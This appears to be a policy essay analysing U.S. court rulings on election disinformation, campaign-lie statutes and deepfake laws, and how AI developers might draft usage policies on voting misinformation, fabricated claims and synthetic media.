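Minnesota lets people with felony convictions vote once they leave prison, even if they are still under supervision. Reason's *Court Partly Blocks Minnesota Law Restricting False Statements* (2026) explains that the state constitution bars felons from voting "unless restored to civil rights", and that a statute restores their right to vote whenever they are not incarcerated. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, the group from the clothing case, argues that the constitution doesn't allow this because people still under supervision have not regained their civil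 rights. It tried to challenge the statute in state court, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that its members had no standing to sue.

The Alliance then sued to block Minnesota's law on false voting information, fearing that officials would use it against the group. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2023) argued that the law reaches only unprotected speech, because it applies only to people who know a statement is false and intend to stop someone from voting. The federal trial judge sided with the state. Democracy Docket's *Minnesota Law Prohibiting Election Disinformation and Voter Intimidation Upheld by Federal Judge* quotes her as saying the state "undoubtedly has a compelling interest" in curbing false claims meant to keep people from the polls.

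In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit reversed part of that decision. The state accepted that saying who should be able to vote is protected speech, but distinguished this from saying who is able to vote. Judge Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, rejected that distinction. Each side relied on a real legal text to support a contestable reading, and the government could not endorse one reading and make the other a crime.

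Stras also read the *Mansky* footnote narrowly. He reasoned that the word "may" does not mean a state can always prohibit misleading messages, and that false statements about voting are not a category of speech that American law has traditionally left unprotected. Fraud is such a category, but it requires a victim who relied on the lie, while Minnesota's law requires only that the speaker intended to impede a voter.

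That meant applying strict scrutiny, under which a law that restricts speech because of its content survives only if the state has narrowly tailored it to a compelling interest. Minnesota's law failed that test, partly because the state already had contact details for every felon under supervision and could have told them their rights. The law was also one-sided, because it banned telling eligible people that they couldn't vote but didn't ban telling 16-year-olds that they could. The court ordered a preliminary injunction that protects only the Alliance and its members.

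The reasoning about reliance in *Ellison* could apply well beyond disputes over felons. The Wednesday text also does not meet the test for fraud if nobody falls for it, so other courts that followed *Ellison* would apply strict scrutiny to a ban on false election dates. Such a ban should have a better chance of surviving, because nobody has a list of the people who received a false text the night before an election, and the date has only one reasonable reading.

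The knowledge requirement should have protected the Alliance, which evidently believes its own reading of the constitution, but Anoka County filed a claim against the group anyway. Such a requirement protects honest speakers only if the people enforcing the rule take it seriously, whether they are county attorneys or a developer's staff.

If someone on parole in Minnesota asks whether they can vote, an assistant should say that state law allows it, and can add that the Alliance disputes this on constitutional grounds. It can also help the Alliance write an op-ed making its case. It should not help anyone write a notice to residents of a halfway house that presents the Alliance's theory as settled law and threatens them with arrest.

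### Turning the law into a usage policy

A developer can base its rule on the state laws by prohibiting knowingly false statements about voting procedure or eligibility that are intended or likely to stop someone from voting. "Procedure" has to include how people may vote and what will happen to them if they do, or the rule would not cover the Detroit robocalls.

The developer doesn't have to prove every element before acting. Declining to write a false date doesn't harm an honest user, who wants the right one, so the developer can withhold a single output if it contains a false statement that is likely to suppress votes. Suspending an account harms the user far more and should require evidence that they knew the statement was false, which the conversation often provides. If a user is told that the election is on Tuesday and still asks for a message saying Wednesday, the developer has most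 of the evidence it needs, because an honest volunteer would correct the message.

This only works if the model knows the current rules. Courts and legislatures change deadlines, polling hours and identification rules, sometimes shortly before an election, and a model may have learned the old version. Assistants also make mistakes when voters ask them about the rules directly. If the user and the model disagree, the user may be relying on an old flyer, or the model may be out of date. The model should check the election office's current page, or direct the user to it, before treating the disagreement as a sign of bad faith.

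Jokes are harder to judge because the person telling one knows that it is false. Mackey testified that he expected anyone who saw his images to know that people can't vote from home, and that he hoped to rile the media and the Clinton campaign. Even if that is true, the images gave a working number and his posts used Clinton's campaign slogans as hashtags, so a stranger who saw one out of context had little reason to suspect a joke. Whether a reader could follow the instruction is a better test than whether the writer was joking. By that test, "Democrats vote by shouting out of the window" is safe to write, but a picture that looks like a campaign advertisement and gives a plausible method of voting is not, even if the user says it is satire.

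The county clerk who wants a fake message for training poll workers also knows it is false, but doesn't intend to stop anyone from voting. The model can't verify that intent. Kramer also claimed a good purpose, saying he made the Biden call to warn the public about AI, but he sent it to real voters. The model can write a sample that shows trainees what a suppression message looks like but is nearly useless for fraud, by setting it in an invented county, using a past election and building the word "sample" into the text. If the clerk needs an unmarked version for a realistic drill, the developer could offer it through an account it has verified as belonging to an election office.

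### Honest calls to stay home

People also discourage others from voting without telling lies. Opposition parties boycott elections that they consider rigged, and some religious groups abstain on principle. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law fails unless a majority of eligible voters take part, so opponents of repeal regularly campaign against it by urging people to stay home.

Anthropic allows all of this, since its ban covers only deception and intimidation. OpenAI's unqualified ban on "demobilization activities" is less clear. "Activities" may refer only to organised efforts, in which case a student's essay on whether to vote would be allowed. But OpenAI doesn't say so, and a model or reviewer applying the rule literally could refuse an Italian campaigner's leaflet.

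People who hide who they are often try to discourage others from voting, which is one argument for OpenAI's broader ban. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as Black American activists and urged their followers not to vote. Many of those posts stated opinions, so a rule against false voting information would not have covered them. Anthropic's policy would, because it forbids fake personas whatever they argue for. OpenAI's ban therefore mainly adds protection against people who discourage voting openly, such as a campaign that sends its opponent's supporters accurate but dispiriting news under its own name. That tactic is ugly, but if the worry is how many people it reaches, OpenAI could extend its limits on large-scale campaign messaging to cover it without restricting single essays and leaflets.

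Kramer's script would need only a few changes to be honest. A Democratic activist could record the call in their own voice, give their name, say who paid for it, and argue that the primary isn't worth anyone's time. They would have to drop the suggestion that voting on Tuesday would limit a person's vote in November. Anthropic's rule on voter suppression would allow that script, but OpenAI's ban on demobilization, read literally, would not.

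## False statements about candidates and issues

Most political lies are about candidates and issues rather than voting procedures. A campaign might invent an unemployment figure or falsely say that an opponent took a bribe, and American governments have less power to stop those lies than to stop a text message with the wrong election date. The Eighth Circuit has narrowed this difference by making it harder to punish lies about voting too, but there are good reasons to treat the two differently. No public office publishes the right answer on whether a mayor "wasted" money, as one does for an election date. Candidates also have an obvious motive to rebut lies about their own records. And the officials who would enforce a law against campaign lies are often candidates themselves or owe their jobs to one.

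### An honest mistake and a deliberate lie

In 1979 Carl Brown, a candidate for county commissioner in Kentucky, promised on television to cut the job's salary by $3,000 a year. State law fixed the salary, so he couldn't legally keep the promise. He withdrew it four days later and won by about 10,000 votes. The loser, Earl Hartlage, sued to void the election, and a Kentucky appeals court sided with him, ruling that Brown had tried to buy votes. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982).

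Justice Brennan, who wrote the main opinion, rejected the comparison with vote-buying because Brown had made his offer openly and every taxpayer stood to gain from it. He then considered whether Kentucky could punish the promise simply for being false. Under the state's rule, a candidate forfeited the office even for a good-faith error that was quickly corrected, and Brennan thought such strict liability would chill debate. He added that answering speech with more speech works particularly well in a campaign, because an opponent will usually notice a candidate's mistake and correct it. But nobody had shown that Brown knew his promise was false, so the Court didn't decide what a state may do about a candidate who lies.

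Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, deliberately lied at a board meeting by saying he had received the Medal of Honor. A federal statute made that lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the statute by six votes to three, but the six justices in favor disagreed about why.

Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's argument that the First Amendment has a general exception for false statements. The law may punish lies in settings such as perjury, fraud and defamation, where they cause a recognised kind of harm. Elsewhere Kennedy applied strict scrutiny, and the statute failed because the government couldn't show that it was needed. Alvarez's lie had been exposed without any help from prosecutors. People thought he was a phony even before the FBI began investigating, and once the lie became public he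 was ridiculed online and a colleague called on him to resign.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny, a more forgiving test that weighs a law's harm to speech against its benefits and asks whether a narrower law would work. He thought this test suited lies about easily checked facts, and he suggested that Congress could write a better statute, such as one requiring proof of specific harm. He said political lies are more likely to change what people do, but warned that prosecuting them is "particularly dangerous" because the prosecution could itself swing the election. He also worried that prosecutors might enforce the law selectively, for example by charging a pacifist who invents a war record while ignoring similar lies by others.

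The three dissenters would have upheld the statute, but even they accepted that, in broad areas, punishing supposedly false speech would put true speech at risk.

### Five state laws against campaign lies

Many states have had laws against lying in campaigns, and courts have mostly ruled against them. Justice Johnson's lead opinion in *Rickert v. State, Public Disclosure Com'n* (2007) struck down Washington's law. After *Alvarez*, Judge Beam rejected a Minnesota law for the Eighth Circuit in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2014), and Justice Cordy rejected a Massachusetts law for that state's highest court in *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015). The Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's law in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), and the Fourth Circuit held in *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023) that North Carolina's was probably unconstitutional.

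| Case | What the law punished | The disputed speech | Main ground of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickert*, Washington | Advertising with a false statement of material fact about a candidate, made knowingly or recklessly | A senator "voted to close a facility for the developmentally challenged" | The law covered statements that defame nobody |
| *281 Care Committee*, Minnesota | Campaign material that is knowingly or recklessly false about the effect of a ballot question | Arguments against school-funding measures; the groups sued before anyone charged them | The law invited tactical complaints, and rebuttal was a less restrictive remedy |
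| *Lucas*, Massachusetts | Knowingly false statements that tend to help or hurt a candidate, or are meant to affect a ballot question | A legislator "chose convicted felons over the safety of our families" | The law went far beyond fraud and defamation, in breach of the state constitution |
| *Susan B. Anthony List*, Ohio | Knowingly or recklessly false statements about a candidate, meant to affect the result | A congressman who backed the Affordable Care Act had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion | The law covered trivial falsehoods and did not screen out frivolous complaints |
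| *Grimmett*, North Carolina | "Derogatory reports" about a candidate, made knowingly or recklessly | A district attorney had left 1,500 rape kits on a shelf | The text could reach true statements, and it singled out criticism of candidates |

The laws in Washington, Minnesota, Ohio and North Carolina all borrowed a version of *actual malice*, the standard that the Supreme Court set for defamation of public officials in New York Times v. Sullivan. A speaker acts with actual malice by knowing that a statement is false or by recklessly disregarding whether it is. Legislators evidently hoped that this would make their statutes safe. In Washington it didn't, because the justices in the majority read *Sullivan* as removing protection only from defamatory lies, and saying how a senator voted on a camp need not damage his reputation. (Johnson's opinion had only four votes. Chief Justice Alexander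 supplied the fifth on the narrower ground that the state may penalise defamatory political speech but had gone further than that.)

Johnson also objected that Washington's governor appointed the commission that enforced the law. In a re-election year, the governor's own appointees would decide whether to fine the governor's critics. The statute also let candidates lie about themselves, an exemption that makes more sense in a law meant to protect politicians than in one meant to protect elections.

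*Lucas* shows how a candidate can use such a law as a campaign tactic. Melissa Lucas ran a political action committee that mailed brochures attacking Brian Mannal, a state legislator. Two weeks before the 2014 election, Mannal applied for a criminal complaint against her, held a press conference and announced that the brochures "could put her behind bars". The committee withheld a radio advertisement. Mannal won by 205 votes, and the probable cause hearing took place more than a month after the election. A court official then charged Lucas, although the state's lawyers later argued that the brochures were opinions and that the statute didn't cover them.

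Ohio's experience suggests that case wasn't unusual. The state's attorney general told the Supreme Court how its law worked in practice, even though his office was also defending it. Beam repeats his figures for 2001 to 2010. The state's elections commission found violations in 90 cases. It dismissed 260 for lack of probable cause and another 48 after a hearing, and 112 ended because the complainant withdrew or stopped pursuing the matter, typically once the election was over. Fewer than one in five of those cases therefore ended in a finding of a violation. The figures don't show how many complainants acted in bad faith, but a speaker who had done nothing wrong still had to answer the complaint at the busiest point of the campaign.

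Disputes over what counts as a fact also caused trouble. In Minnesota, supporters of a $25.6 million school bond challenged 17 statements in an opponent's leaflet. A judge threw out 14 at the start, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month-long process because each was true, an opinion or not covered by the law. Cordy pointed out that even a claim about a voting record, which looks factual, can require a close study of legislative history that nobody has time for before polling day.

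The Ohio case began when Congressman Steve Driehaus threatened legal action against a billboard company over an advertisement attacking him, and the company refused to run it. The Sixth Circuit considered it a flaw in the law that it applied to such intermediaries. Companies that only carry a message have little reason to fight for it, and the same applies to AI companies whose products help write one.

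### What defamation and fraud still cover

A candidate can still sue for defamation over a false statement that damages their reputation, but they must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. This means proving that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it and published it anyway, so a volunteer who just failed to check isn't liable.

Many campaign lies fall outside defamation law. A ballot measure has no reputation to damage, and a candidate who invents a career for himself defames nobody. Driehaus also sued over the abortion claim and lost. The trial judge reasoned that falsely linking a politician to a mainstream political position can't be defamatory. False accusations of crime are the clearest case for a suit, but any damages come long after the election.

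Fraud law doesn't cover most campaign lies either. In Massachusetts, as Cordy explained, a plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement of material fact, intending the victim to act on it, and that the victim reasonably relied on it and suffered damage as a result. A voter who believes an invented unemployment figure and votes on it hasn't lost anything that fraud law usually protects. If the campaign uses the same figure to solicit donations, it may well have committed fraud. Congress used a similar idea to replace the statute that Alvarez struck down. The 2013 version, as Hudson explains in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, punishes lies about military service told to obtain money, property or other tangible benefits.

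### The argument for punishing campaign lies

Justice Madsen, dissenting in *Rickert*, called the decision "an invitation to lie with impunity". She relied on Garrison v. Louisiana (1964), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the deliberate lie, used as a political tool, is at odds with the premises of democratic government. She argued that the actual malice standard already gives honest speakers all the protection they need. It excuses careless mistakes and doesn't apply to opinion, and courts can review a commission's decisions. She also drew on work by the law professor William Marshall to argue that lies do harm that a defamation suit doesn't repair. They misinform voters, draw campaigns into answering attacks, and may discourage decent people from running for office.

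Minnesota's lawyers added that rebuttal fails in some predictable situations. A lie in the last days of a campaign leaves no time for a reply, and the trial judge thought that a poorly funded group might never be heard over a rich one. Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar, argues more broadly in *Cheap Speech* (2022) that the internet has made false claims cheap to spread and weakened the newspapers that used to check them. But he proposes only a narrow ban, on lies about when, where and how people vote.

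Beam replied to the point about timing that if rebuttal comes too late, legal action does too, because a tribunal won't reach a decision before polling day. That is persuasive about Minnesota's procedure. He also held that the actual malice requirement protects a speaker only at the end of the process, while most of the damage comes from the complaint at the start. The facts of *Lucas* support him on both points.

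The courts' confidence in rebuttal is less well supported. Johnson noted that the senator in *Rickert* won with about 79% of the vote after answering the false claim, but a senator that popular could probably have won without answering it. Beam presumed that rebuttal would be enough because Minnesota had offered no persuasive evidence to the contrary. Under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that it needs the law, so these decisions establish only that the states failed to prove rebuttal inadequate. A developer writing a usage policy has no reason to assume that rebuttal works.

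### Which of the courts' reasons apply to a developer

The objection that officials would be judging their rivals mostly doesn't apply to AI developers, since they aren't on the ballot. They can still get the facts wrong, and disputed facts may be harder for a model to assess than for a court because the model has only seconds. For example, it might have to determine whether a vote on a 900-page budget was a vote against a youth camp.

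Late complaints also matter, but only when a developer acts against accounts. Suppose a campaign reports its opponent's account for "misinformation" a week before the election, and the developer suspends the account while it investigates. The opponent loses its drafting tool for the final week, much as the committee in *Lucas* lost its radio advertisement. Anthropic needs a safeguard against this because it now allows itself to act on suspicion. A developer could require a person to read the conversations in question before it suspends an account over a rival's complaint, and it could hear election appeals within a day or so. Even a warning could deter campaigns from writing accurate attack ads as well as false ones.

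In these cases, Washington and Massachusetts were punishing people for what they had said, but an assistant that grants a request for a false statement writes the statement itself. The request often makes the falsity obvious. If a user types "make up a quote where she admits taking the money", nobody needs a hearing to establish what the user knew. A refusal also comes before publication, so Beam's reply about timing doesn't apply. And it restricts very little of the user's expression in the sense the courts care about, because the user can still say everything they believe about the candidate.

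A model's refusal to write false claims makes the most difference when someone wants fabricated supporting material, such as a twelve-page "leaked" memo with plausible letterhead and footnotes, or a poll with a sample size and a margin of error. It does little to prevent one-line lies, which anyone can write without help.

Models also produce falsehoods that nobody requested. A campaign worker who asks for "three statistics on rents" may get one that is made up, publish it in good faith and face a public correction. The worker has broken no sensible rule. A usage policy governs customers, so it can't fix this. The developer has to train the model to leave a gap or say that it has no source.

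### Fabrication and spin

A workable rule is for an AI to refuse to invent facts, quotations, documents or statistics and present them as real, but to help with opinion, hyperbole, selective emphasis and contested readings of a record. For most requests, the test is whether the claim has a real basis. Under this rule, an AI can help write "Her housing plan is a disaster," because that is an opinion about a real plan. It would refuse to write "Her housing plan will cost each family $4,000, according to the city auditor" if the auditor never wrote that.

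The words "presents as real" are meant to protect the work of novelists, satirists and teachers. A writer can invent any confession for a fictional senator, or for a real one in a sketch that nobody could mistake for news.

Users often supply claims that the model can't check. For example, a volunteer might ask for a leaflet saying that the incumbent missed 40 council meetings. The model shouldn't refuse, because people who follow local politics know a great deal that isn't in any training data. It can write the leaflet and suggest citing the attendance record. It should be more careful with an accusation that a named person committed a crime, because a mistake there does more harm and might expose the user to a lawsuit. In that case, the model can reasonably ask for a court record and decline to state the accusation as fact without one.

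If the available evidence contradicts a user's claim, the model should say so before it writes anything. A user who asks for a leaflet giving the unemployment rate as 12%, when the official figure is 4%, may be repeating what a friend said or may have newer numbers than the model. If the user accepts that the figure is wrong but still wants it in the leaflet, the user is asking for a fabrication.

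### An ad that says an opponent "voted to cut" a programme

In *Rickert*, Marilou Rickert's flyer said that her opponent, Senator Tim Sheldon, had voted to close a facility for the developmentally challenged. The Spokesman-Review reported that he had voted against the state budget, largely because it authorised closing the facility, a camp. Rickert later said she meant that he hadn't argued hard enough to keep it open. The commission also found that the camp was not a facility for the developmentally challenged.

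An assistant that has the voting record should decline to write Rickert's sentence and offer this one instead: "Tim Sheldon didn't fight hard enough to save the camp." This version is harsh and probably unfair, but it is an opinion about something real, and Sheldon can answer it. Unlike the original, it doesn't claim that he cast a vote that never took place.

Most "voted to cut" claims are harder to judge. Suppose a food programme received $10 million last year. If the opponent voted for a budget that gave it $9 million, the ad is literally true, even if the opponent accepted the cut only to get other things in the budget. The campaign has no duty to explain that. If the budget instead gave the programme $10.2 million while prices rose 5%, "cut" is a fair reading in real terms, though the opponent will call it a lie. The model should write both ads, and mentioning inflation in the second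 would help the campaign.

Now suppose the governor proposed $12 million and the opponent voted for $11 million. The programme grew, but "voted to cut the food programme" would lead most readers to think it had shrunk. Politicians routinely describe a smaller increase as a cut, so the claim is arguably a contested reading, though only barely. "Voted to cut $1 million from the governor's food plan" makes the same attack accurately. A good assistant would suggest that wording and explain why, but reviewers probably shouldn't treat the first version as a violation if the user insists on it.

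Often the user won't say how the opponent voted. The model can then ask which vote the ad refers to, or look up the vote itself. An honest campaign can answer in a minute, and the answer would have revealed Rickert's mistake.

Most of the other disputed statements in the five cases are permissible. The Ohio billboard characterised a real vote on a real law, and people still disagree about whether it did so fairly. In North Carolina, a campaign can document the number of untested kits, while whether a district attorney or the police should have dealt with them is an argument about responsibility. The Massachusetts brochures also claimed that Mannal had earned nearly $140,000 in public money by representing criminals. An assistant should ask for a source for the sum but doesn't need one for the line about convicted felons.

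### Claims that an election was stolen

People call elections "stolen" for different reasons. Some Democrats said this about the 2000 presidential election because the Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida. Others say it about gerrymandered districts, or about a race in which one side spent ten times as much as the other. These are judgments about fairness, and an assistant should help people argue them.

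The claim that fraudulent votes changed the result of the 2020 presidential election is a factual claim, and it is false. Dozens of lawsuits failed to establish it, and a hand count in Georgia confirmed that Biden had won the state. An assistant should say the claim is false when asked directly, and it should refuse to fabricate evidence for it, such as an affidavit from an invented poll worker or a made-up table of dead voters.

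An op-ed under the user's own name is a harder case. The writer may object to how officials changed postal voting rules during the pandemic, which did happen, and conclude that the election was stolen. Under the distinction drawn here, the assistant can help with the argument about the rules and leave the conclusion in as the writer's opinion, while telling the writer what the recounts found and declining to add specific false claims in support. The conclusion may do more damage than the details, because readers remember it. But a model that removed the word "stolen" from everyone's op-eds would also have to decide whether writers could use it about Florida in 2000, and about every close race where the evidence was still coming in.

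Some allegations of election fraud are true. In 2018 a Republican candidate appeared to have won a US House seat in North Carolina by about 900 votes. The state elections board refused to certify the result and ordered a new election after investigators found that an operative working for his campaign had run an illegal operation to collect absentee ballots. An assistant that treated all allegations of fraud as misinformation would have been useless to the people who exposed this one. In the days after a vote, an assistant should help users request records, list discrepancies, petition for a recount and write accounts that separate what they saw from what they suspect.

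Accusations against a named company or person need care because false ones can be defamatory. In 2023, Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion, a maker of voting machines, over broadcasts claiming that Dominion machines had rigged the 2020 election. If a user wants to publish a similar claim about the clerk who ran the local count, the assistant should ask what the evidence is.

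Besides its ban on false or misleading information, Anthropic's usage policy forbids promoting "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity", and encouraging or facilitating the disruption of vote counting or certification. The rule on disruption is the easiest to apply, because it concerns what someone urges people to do. A reviewer doesn't have to decide who won to enforce it against someone organising a crowd to block a count. The policy gives no guidance on a fraud claim that officials are still investigating.

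### What a ban on "misleading" information would catch

As worded, Anthropic's ban on "false or misleading information" about candidates, parties and policies is broader than any of the five laws in the table. Each law required the speaker to be at least reckless, and none covered statements merely for being misleading. Anthropic's clause has neither limit. A separate section of the policy bans "deceptive or misleading information" about people, events and laws, whether or not an election is involved. The people who enforce these rules will face the difficulties the courts described.

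Taken literally, "misleading" would cover nearly everything in the five cases. Sheldon, Mannal, Driehaus and the North Carolina prosecutor all thought voters were being misled, and each had a point. The word would also cover both versions of the food programme ad that depend on what "cut" means. It might even cover the claim that a tax plan will ruin small businesses, since some economists would surely disagree. A fair reviewer would have to investigate the budget or the tax plan, and one without time to do so would be tempted to favour whichever side sounded more reasonable.

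A statement can mislead without being false. If police interview a candidate who witnessed a murder, the headline "Police question candidate over murder" is true, but nearly every reader will think the candidate is a suspect. A rule that bans only false statements would allow that headline, and a clever liar could deceive voters using only statements like it.

Anthropic could define "misleading" in a way that keeps that use of the word and excludes most of the others. A statement would be misleading if it led an ordinary reader to believe a specific claim that someone could check and find false. The murder headline is misleading under this definition because it leads readers to believe that the candidate is a suspect, which is false. The op-ed that leaves out the budget overruns is not misleading, because it gives readers a good opinion of the candidate but no particular false belief. The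 ad about the $11 million budget might be misleading, since a reader would probably conclude that spending fell, and the reviewer would have to decide how an ordinary reader understands "cut".

The definition would also need to require that the user knew the statement was false, at least for suspensions. Otherwise, Carl Brown would have broken Anthropic's rule by making the salary promise, which he believed he could keep.

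## Synthetic voices, images and invented quotations

When a leaflet quotes an opponent, readers have to trust the campaign that the quotation is real. A realistic fake video also appears to supply the proof, because viewers seem to watch the opponent say the words and don't think they are trusting anyone.

*Synthetic media* means images, audio or video made or altered with AI, and a *deepfake* is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a deepfake from the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who hoped to run against Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. In it, Ossoff appears to say that he voted to keep the government shut down and wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". The campaign could have offered its own opinion that Ossoff's votes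 show he doesn't care about farmers, but the video presents that opinion as Ossoff's own admission.

A March 2026 ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee is harder to judge. It shows a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, talking to the camera for more than a minute. Most of what the deepfake reads comes from Talarico's real social media posts, but it also praises them with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, CNN's Daniel Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever made those remarks.

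A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that these were Talarico's real words and that the ad only visualised them. That is true of the posts but not of the invented remarks. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, replied that seeing the candidate read them "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive. He has a point even about the posts alone, because a viewer would conclude that Talarico is still proud of every word, which old posts can't prove.

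By October 11, campaigns and their allies, mostly Republicans, had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures reported by Axios and quoted in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). These ads do not necessarily contain deepfakes.

### Parody uses the same technique

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Parody works by resembling its target, so a more accurate voice makes it funnier but also more likely to deceive people.

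Kohls labelled the video as parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was parody, and a court later heard evidence that a governor and a US senator had found it realistic. A developer whose software made the voice could have enforced its usage policy against Kohls but not against people who only reposted the video, so it has to expect that some viewers will see the video without its label.

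Other parodies mislead people about a candidate's views even when the events shown are obviously invented. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, published an AI video of Talarico in a dress, singing a rewritten "My Favorite Things". Few people would think he had really performed it, but the lyrics list "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favourite things. Tuquero (2026) points out in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. The lyrics would give the same false impression in writing, so a developer should judge them by its rule on claims about candidates, whatever it decides about the realistic likeness.

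### How state deepfake laws work

By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Federal courts had blocked laws in two more states, California and Hawaii. Most of the 29 allow labeled deepfakes. Axios lists Minnesota, Texas and Maryland as the states with bans, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Oregon.

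Most of the laws cover only media realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the events happened, a limit meant to exempt cartoons and obvious jokes. The laws differ more in their other elements.

| Law | Mental state | Period | Effect of a label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Intent to deceive, and to hurt a candidate or influence the result | 30 days before an election | None | Up to a year in jail |
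| Minnesota | Knowing, or having reason to know, that it is a deepfake, and intending to injure a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before an election or party nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | No written exemption, but courts treat labelled parody as outside the law | Criminal penalties; a state or local candidate also forfeits the nomination or office |
| Hawaii (blocked) | Recklessness about the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | February to the general election in even-numbered years | Exempt if the label met detailed requirements | Petty misdemeanor for a first offence; fines and civil suits |

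Texas's short period explains why its ban, one of the strictest in the country, didn't apply to the Talarico ad in March.

The laws mostly punish people who distribute deepfakes and typically exempt news organisations and platforms. Hawaii's also exempted developers of the technology used to make deepfakes. An AI company therefore can't rely on these laws to decide what its own tools should produce.

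### Kohls v. Bonta

In response to Musk's post, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes in September 2024, and Kohls sued the same day.

The bill AB 2839 applied to people who post deepfakes. It covered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for "an authentic record" of a candidate saying or doing something, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that could undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue, even over a repost. The law allowed parody only if it was labeled as manipulated.

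Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839, California's election deepfake law, on August 29, 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in addressing them, but he found that the law failed strict scrutiny. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Unlike defamation and fraud law, it didn't require anyone to have been harmed. California also hadn't shown that milder measures, such as fact-checking, public education, or a narrower law on false statements about when and how to vote, would fail.

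Mendez also found the law too vague. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. Such a video might please her supporters and offend everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

California argued that AB 2839 did not apply to parody, because nobody mistakes parody for an authentic record. Mendez replied that people had believed these videos were real, and that the state itself had earlier said a voter could believe the Harris video. Parodists would therefore have needed to add the label, which would have filled the screen on many videos. Mendez wrote that a mandatory label "would kill the joke". California suggested dropping the size requirement, but the remaining rule would have required labels on satire and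 not on fakes meant to deceive.

According to Goldman's *Court Enjoins California's Anti-"Political Deepfakes" Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, Mendez suggested in his preliminary ruling of October 2024 that a labelling rule alone might be constitutional. The final order is less favourable to labelling rules because it applies strict scrutiny to compelled labels too. It didn't rule on AB 2355, a separate California law that WashU Law's *Political Media* describes as requiring political committees to label ads they generate or substantially alter with AI. The injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee (a satirical site) and one other plaintiff, so it is narrower than news reports suggest.

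The second bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election. Judge Mendez blocked it under Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) covers X Corp. and Rumble, a video platform, and leaves the First Amendment claims undecided. California then agreed, in a *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), not to enforce the law against any online platform unless an appeals court sets the judgment aside. Section 230 may not protect AI developers in the same way, because their models make the content.

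California appealed in September 2025. As of August 2026, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page that Kohls's lawyers have kept updated, described appeal briefs about AB 2655 but listed no Ninth Circuit ruling.

In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the state's law for similar reasons. Its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the state could protect voters through corrections and media literacy. The state's own expert agreed that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected only that it would take more resources than a ban. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of President Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green, whom she opposes. People who follow Hawaiian politics would probably laugh at that image, but others might take it as news.

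Both states have since tried laws that don't single out elections. California now requires disclosure of AI-generated images, and Hawaii prohibits deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent.

### The Minnesota cases and the federal bill

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) ruled against both in February 2026 without deciding whether the ban is constitutional. He held that Kohls lacked standing because his video was labelled as parody. He reasoned that such a video wouldn't lead a reasonable person to believe its events happened, so it isn't a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without a label. But she had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction, so the court refused to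 block the law before trial.

In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title, not in the video itself. It said Minnesota's definition depends on how realistic the video is. This is a reasonable objection to Colloton's reading, and the word's placement also explains how Franson's followers saw the video with no warning.

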